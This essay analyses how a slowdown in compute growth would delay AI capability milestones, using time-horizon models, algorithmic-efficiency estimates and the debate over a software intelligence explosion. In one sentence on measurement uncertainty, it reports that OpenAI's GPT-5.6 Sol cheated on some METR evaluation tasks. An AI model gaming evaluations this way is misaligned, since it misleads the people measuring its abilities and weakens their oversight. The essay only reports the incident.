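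Weak revenue is better evidence but still ambiguous, because customers may adopt a capable technology slowly, or competition may push prices too low for anyone to profit. Direct tests of new models' abilities are more informative, but they become harder to interpret once a crash has begun, because developers with less compute will produce weaker models whether or not their methods still work. The most useful results would come from the months just before the crash, when developers still had the compute they had planned on.

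## How much delay follows from slower growth in computing power?

Slower growth in compute delays any goal that needs a fixed amount of it. It may also slow algorithmic progress (improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable model), because developers use compute to test new ideas. The size of the delay depends mostly on how closely algorithmic progress follows growth in compute.

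*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that growth in AI capability slows in proportion to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of AI capability.

### What a time horizon measures

They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR gives the same software tasks to people and to AI agents, then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

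GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a particular two-hour task could be far from 50%.

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who knew the code would probably be faster. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to superintelligence, or whether any would. Time horizon is still useful here because it has grown fairly steadily for years, so we can estimate how much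 a hardware slowdown would reduce that growth.

### Why half the compute growth gives half the progress

The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y* | 50% time horizon |
| *C* | Compute used for training |
| *E* | Compute used for experiments |
| *A* | Quality of algorithms, as a multiplier on training compute |
| *γ* | Percentage rise in *Y* from a 1% rise in *A* × *C* |
| *λ* | How much more research comes from more experiments |
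| *β* | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |

Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *F* can be any smooth function. If algorithms become twice as good, the effect is the same as doubling the training compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how many experiments researchers can run and on how good the algorithms already are:

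d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. The bottom of that fraction rises as algorithms improve, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Algorithms can therefore keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing too. Once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, the growth rates (written *g*) satisfy

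*g*(*A*) = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*(*E*)

Whitfill and colleagues then observe that time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model that is possible only if *γ* was constant as well. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, *g*, and the equations combine into

*g*(*Y*) = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

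The growth rate of compute, *g*, is multiplied by a constant, so halving it halves the growth rate of time horizons. The estimates are about 0.454 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which makes the constant about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, and time horizons double 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months, which is very close to the seven months METR had measured. If compute only doubles every year, time horizons double every 13.6 months.

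Almost half the lost growth in time horizons comes from slower algorithmic progress. If algorithms had kept improving at their old rate regardless of hardware, halving compute growth would have cut time-horizon growth by only about a quarter, raising the doubling time from 7 months to about 9.4. Much of the disagreement about hardware limits is over how much algorithmic progress depends on compute growth.

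### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether *γ* is constant. Each family includes models of several sizes, built with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If *γ* is constant and *A* is fixed within each family, a graph of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

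The analysis fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels.

The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the largest model less text for its size than developers would normally use. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with what a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, R-squared rose to 0.949.

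The fit is good, but it is weak support for a forecast that runs into the 2030s. Most of the time horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks. The researchers ran Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would. The 30 points come from far fewer than 30 models, because the same model appears once for each benchmark. Both model families predate the large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) behind much of the recent progress. The test covers only the link between training compute and time horizon, so it provides no evidence that algorithms improve in step with compute for experiments, which is the more doubtful half of the model.

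Some flattening remained even after the adjustment. A curve that allows for it fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. Under that curve, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years later than the old trend implies, rather than two years later. The delay is longer because if each tenfold rise in compute yields a smaller gain than the one before, developers need more tenfold rises, and a slowdown in compute growth delays each of them.

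### The projection from OpenAI's spending plan

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They projected compute to 2030 from OpenAI's spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025, assuming that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assume it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

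If computing power grows more slowly, AI that completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If a milestone is *n* doublings of task length away at that point, and each doubling takes *D* months instead of *d*, the delay is *n* × (*D* − *d*) months. A task AI can complete before 2028 isn't delayed. In the projection, one-week tasks are delayed by two years and one-month tasks by four. A working month is two doublings longer than a working week, so these rounded figures imply that each doubling takes about 19 months after the slowdown, up from seven.

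Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay, just as requiring longer tasks does. An AI's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, so the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach a given task length and has more of them left when growth slows.

### An example from the latest measurements

By 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR called the model's result the upper end of what it could measure, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model a time horizon of about four hours at 80% reliability.

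Suppose the next doublings start from those figures, 16 hours and four hours. A working week is 40 hours, a month 160 and a year 2,000:

| Task | Reliability | Doublings needed | If each takes 7 months | If each takes 14 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| One month | 50% | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| One month | 80% | 5.3 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |
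| One year | 50% | 7.0 | 4.1 years | 8.1 years | 4.1 years |
| One year | 80% | 9.0 | 5.2 years | 10.5 years | 5.2 years |

In this example, the delay in reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability is about half what Whitfill and colleagues projected, even though growth slows immediately rather than in 2028. The delay is shorter because AI is much closer to completing such tasks than it was when they wrote, and because they assumed a more severe slowdown.

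The delay is even shorter if the starting trend is faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but 131 days since 2023. At the 131-day rate, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 1.2 years, and halving the growth rate would delay this by another 1.2 years.

The starting point is very uncertain, too. METR's estimate of the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, Metavert reports, so its time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR considers none of those figures robust. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)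 reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is equivalent to only about two months of progress.

The starting point is much lower when measured on everyday work. Naam cites company data in which AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools). Going from 16 minutes to one-month tasks would take 9.2 doublings, or 5.4 years at seven months per doubling and 10.8 years at 14 months. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR uses people who are new to the project, while an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold, and OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

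METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, though newer models were getting closer. Superintelligence would need this kind of judgment at least as much as coding skill.

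### How the model's assumptions held up in 2026

Time horizons grew faster than the model's trend of doubling every seven months. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so the trend would have given about five and a half hours by May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's was roughly three times that.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 implies 50% faster growth. For the proportional rule to hold, compute that had been quadrupling every year would have had to start growing eightfold a year. OpenAI tripled its compute spending in 2026, which at 30% more compute per dollar means its compute grew about 3.9-fold. The speedup in time horizons weakens the assumption of steady growth that the derivation rests on, but it doesn't test the predicted slowdown,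 which wasn't due until about 2028.

The speed-up may be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests it happened because developers had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning and quickly raised it towards the amount they use for pretraining, the main stage of training. They can do this only once, and it would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, also predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November update showed no clear sign of a slowdown.

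AI's own help with research is a rival explanation and a bigger problem for the model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But the model also counts compute for experiments, and Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that growth in research compute explains much of the speed-up and AI's own help less than half.

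OpenAI's planned computing spending has also grown since the forecast, from the $350 billion in The Information's 2025 headline to about $750 billion through the end of the decade. A bigger budget doesn't remove the slowdown, because the model depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. If the $750 billion covers 2027 to 2030 and spending rises at an even rate, spending grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If each dollar also buys 30% more compute each year, compute grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

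That is close to half the 2026 growth rate, measured in doublings per year. Under the proportional rule, a seven-month doubling time would become about 13 months. The 14-month column in the table therefore roughly matches OpenAI's current plan, with the slowdown beginning in 2027. The estimate is rough because the bill includes the cost of serving users, and because OpenAI's revenue is behind the plan for paying that bill. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so the leading developer may not slow down when OpenAI does.

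### A model with a square root

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model in which hardware matters much less. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long the United States and China could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. The part that matters for hardware limits is the equation for progress:

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^*ε*

In this equation *F* is a capability index, unrelated to the function *F* in the time-horizon model. It runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. *K* is a developer's total compute, *x* is the share it spends on making models more capable, and *φ* is how productive research is at a given level of capability. Gan sets *ε* at ½, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of compute, and a developer needs four times the compute to progress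 twice as fast.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Better AI also makes research up to ten times as productive. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months.

The research done in those 18 months would take 31.7 months at the starting level of compute. If compute growth halves, to one doubling a year, the same research takes 22.5 months. That is a delay of 4.5 months, whereas under the proportional rule the delay would be 18 months.

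The square root and the six-month doubling time are assumptions, and the 18 months come from an AI Futures Project scenario. Tadepalli uses a similar exponent, 0.45, in a model where software progress also depends on research labour, but that figure comes from another writer's model and isn't an independent measurement.

### A two-year freeze in hardware

Suppose compute stops growing for two years while researchers keep using their existing chips, and then resumes its old growth rate. Under the proportional rule, no progress occurs during those two years, so every later milestone arrives two years late.

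The rule slightly overstates the delay because it assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately. In the full equation for *A*, researchers with a fixed stock of chips continue to find improvements, though each takes longer than the last. How long this helps depends on *λ* and *β* separately, and Whitfill and colleagues give only their ratio. If *β* is between 0.5 and 1 and compute had been growing fourfold a year, a milestone 18 months away arrives 20 to 22 months late. For more distant milestones, the delay approaches the full two years.

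In Gan's model, developers complete 24 of the 31.7 months' worth of research during a two-year freeze in compute growth. The remaining 7.7 months' worth takes 6.3 months once compute starts growing again. The total is about 30 months instead of 18, so the freeze causes a delay of about one year.

| Change in hardware | Delay in the time-horizon model | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth halves permanently | 18 months | 4.5 months |
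| Growth stops for two years, then resumes | 20–24 months | 12 months |
| Growth stops permanently | About 9 to 42 years | 14 months |

The delays in the table are for a milestone that would otherwise be 18 months away. The models differ most in the bottom row because they treat a fixed stock of chips differently. In Gan's model, the pace depends on how much compute a developer has, so progress from the same chips never slows. In the time-horizon model, ideas get harder to find, so the same chips produce less progress each month.

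Gan's low figures also depend on how close the goal is. If reaching it at full speed took 36 months, a slower case that Gan also considers, a two-year freeze would delay it by about 21 months and a permanent freeze by about seven years. The delay does not depend on how much AI speeds up its own research, provided the full-speed time stays the same, because faster research at high capability shortens the final stage by the same amount with or without the freeze.

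The models also cover different periods. Whitfill and colleagues fitted theirs to years when people did nearly all the research, and they don't expect it to hold once AI can improve itself without more hardware. Gan's model starts at about that point. A freeze in the next year or two would therefore probably delay superintelligence by close to the freeze's full length, unless AI has automated most of its own engineering by then. After that, a freeze might cause a delay of about half its length.

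### Whether compute or labour sets the pace

The proportional rule assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. The equation for *A* has a term for experiments but none for researchers, so adding human or AI researchers does not speed up that progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI methods without much more hardware.

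Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the equation. They used an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to OpenAI's algorithmic research and compute for one-third, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the doubling time rises from seven months to about 13. Including researchers makes little difference because their numbers grow slowly and because training compute still affects time horizons directly. Companies that can't afford chips may also stop hiring, which would bring the reduction back towards 50%.

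AI researchers could multiply much faster than people can. In the version with labour, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to compensate. If compute stopped growing completely, research labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year, and the AI researchers would have to share the fixed stock of chips with the experiments.

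## Can better algorithms make up for missing hardware?

A developer that can't buy more chips can still find ways to train better models on the chips it has. By several estimates, training methods improve about as fast as hardware grows. If they kept improving without any new hardware, a funding shortage would slow AI progress much less. But researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips, so a shortage might also slow the improvement in methods.

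### How much less compute the same result needs

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If it took 600 units last year and takes 100 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

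If efficiency rises by a factor of *a* each year, a run that needs *C* operations today will need *C* / *a*^*t* after *t* years. With efficiency rising sixfold each year, a run of 10^27 operations would need 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. Over those two years, the cost of the run on a typical one-gigawatt site would fall from about $1.2 billion to $34 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

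The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used the scoring method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score was falling. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates by Ho, Hans Gundlach, Parker Whitfill and their co-authors, and these vary a lot:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | What a 10^27 run needs after two years |
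|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All of training | 3.5-fold | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Overall capability score | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 |
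| Ho (2026) | All of training | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The highest and lowest estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 44 after only two years, partly because nobody can observe this progress directly. Researchers usually take the growth in capability, subtract what extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to better methods. Any error in the estimate of a model's compute therefore distorts the estimate of how much methods improved, and outsiders have mostly had to guess the compute used for models released since 2024. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, which also costs money. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

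### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently replaced some of this guesswork with data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models were the best in the world when they came out. Yet 10^26 operations is only a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and a one-gigawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in about five days.

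This is the best evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without the biggest training run. It doesn't count the compute used to serve users or to run the experiments that produced the recipe. "Most" is also consistent with the largest models having used more. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated compute for the recent models more than for the older ones, they attributed some progress to hardware that came from better methods, and efficiency has improved more than they calculated.

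Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026 about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the 2026 model's to a choice among 2.1.

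*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

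The measurement doesn't hold compute fixed, so the acceleration doesn't prove that methods have taken over from hardware. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing power at the same time. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any lasting change in the pace of research. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and it fits OpenAI's account fairly well.

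The numbers are also in doubt. The held-out data is small, and Mowshowitz notes a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He thinks the bend could be an artefact but probably isn't.

Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, IT之家 reports. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scores 137. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points to the index, so if Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, the 22-point gain is equivalent to about a 30-fold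 increase in compute. Reinforcement learning also uses many chips, so some of that gain came from hardware.

### Better methods come from experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. They report similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models. If the same split held at Anthropic, the company would use about 9 × 10^26 operations on other research for a model that took 10^26 operations to train. Because research takes so much compute, Kaplan can consistently say that methods drive progress and that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

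Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer that could run only the smaller test might well discard the idea.

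This also affects what the yearly estimates would mean in a shortage. If a company discovers a method and then makes its training runs a thousand times larger, part of the measured gain comes from the larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the company would get only the smaller gain that the method gives at the original size. Gundlach and colleagues' two rows in the table are consistent with this, with methods for small models improving much more slowly than those for large ones.

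A shortage would probably also change what researchers work on. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods. A company that couldn't afford a larger run would have the same incentives. OpenAI's history is a rough precedent. Mowshowitz points out that its pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable through reasoning and other work after pretraining. But OpenAI's total compute grew quickly throughout those years, so it never had to choose between experiments and training.

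### The dispute over a software intelligence explosion

So far, people have supplied most of the ideas for better algorithms. If AI could do this research instead, better algorithms would produce AI that is better at research, which would then find even better algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps speeding up, and a shortage of chips no longer matters.

Tom Davidson, who has argued for years that such an explosion is plausible, explains the dispute with a number called *r*:

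*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is 2, doubling the research effort eventually makes algorithms four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes them only 1.4 times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the effective research effort, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 2, the next two doublings take 4.2 months and 3 months. With *r* at 0.5, they take one year and two years.

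Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The time-horizon model's ratio of 0.95 is the same quantity, with compute for experiments as the only input. These values are so close to the threshold that a small error could put *r* on the other side of it.

Davidson accepts that methods which work best at scale make *r* look too high, but argues that the error is small. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks companies probably make these comparisons every few months, and their training runs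 don't grow much in that time, so the real correction would be smaller still.

That reply is fair if *r* is comfortably above 1. But if research inputs triple each year, the correction in this example lowers *r* from 1.10 to 0.83, so progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question. Until they do, the size of the error will be less certain than its direction.

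### Can more researchers replace chips?

The simple loop also assumes that more AI researchers get proportionally more done. They might instead spend their time queueing for chips to run experiments. How badly that would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of compute. In terms of prices,

*σ* = % change in compute per researcher / % change in wages relative to the price of compute

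If wages rise 10% relative to compute and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, *σ* is about 2. If they use only 5% more, *σ* is about 0.5, because they need the two in fairly fixed proportions. Economists often combine the inputs like this:

*R* = [*a* × *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*a*) × *E*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is labour, *E* is compute for experiments and *a* is the weight on labour. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*). The following table starts with all three quantities at 1, gives labour and compute equal weight, and then adds labour while compute stays fixed:

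| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If *σ* is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research without more chips. If *σ* is 1 or more, enough of them could make up for any shortage of chips. Values slightly below 1 are harder to interpret. They still impose a ceiling, but if it is 16 times today's research effort, for example, developers might reach superintelligence long before they hit it.

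Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as compute got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was well above 1 when they counted raw compute, which would mean labour could replace chips, but close to zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

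The two versions give different results because frontier models grew along with the companies' compute. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more frontier-sized ones if its frontier model has also grown tenfold. The second version seems less favorable to an intelligence explosion, but it also gives a reason to doubt the pessimistic view. If the number of frontier-sized experiments barely grew during years of rapid algorithmic progress, then progress may not need that number to grow. During a hardware freeze, the frontier model would stop growing too, and the company could run as many of those experiments as it does now.

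More efficient methods can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which helps when researchers need to reproduce a particular ability rather than test a full-sized run. But AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

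### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating *σ* by asking how much each improvement in AI currently helps research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would speed up with no growth in staff or training compute. In their model this happens when

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

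The first term is *r*, which they put at 1. The third is 6.5, the number of points the Epoch index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Nobody has measured the second term well, so they solve for it. It has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

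To see whether AI meets the threshold of 15% per point, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Studies from the older model's time found no clear effect of AI on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. That is well below the threshold.

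The conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress goes in. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain and the same growth in inputs, *r* becomes 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, level with the figure from Anthropic's staff. A tenfold gain lowers it to about 7%. (Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold in recent years, which would push the threshold back up.)

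That doesn't put AI over the threshold, because the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) recommends great caution with such self-reported figures. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point, below every version of the threshold. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only one part of research labour and experiments also need compute.

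An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if AI begins to speed up algorithmic progress, the speedup may not last. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI is good at improving, such as low-level code, and half from one it can't yet improve. If AI makes the first process 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the part that AI can't improve.

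### When would a funding shortage stop mattering?

Faster algorithmic progress could offset a hardware shortage without a full intelligence explosion. If compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold each year, effective compute (the product of the two) grows 24-fold. If a shortage cut compute growth to twofold, efficiency would have to rise 12-fold a year to keep the same pace, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 40% faster. If compute stopped growing completely, efficiency would have to rise 24-fold a year, which would require algorithmic progress to be about 77% faster. AI would have to provide that speed-up using existing chips and sustain it as ideas got harder to find. The chips' owners would also need enough money to keep them running.

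Anthropic's recent record would meet this condition if AI's help alone had doubled the overall pace of progress there, which would more than cover a complete freeze. METR estimates that progress has doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

There are several reasons to doubt that it did. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute may explain much of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may also be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a computer can grade. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, similar to one OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's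 models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that.

Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

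OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and people remain central to the work.

The same report has rare evidence on how researchers value agents against chips. Asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher offered 30% of the team's compute, a large share but less than half. The agents are also expensive. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company that ran out of money would have to cut back on agents along with everything else.

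AI agents did poorly when METR tested them directly on improving a training method. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, and the record was already highly optimised, so these results describe agents in mid-2026 and do not establish a limit on what agents can do.

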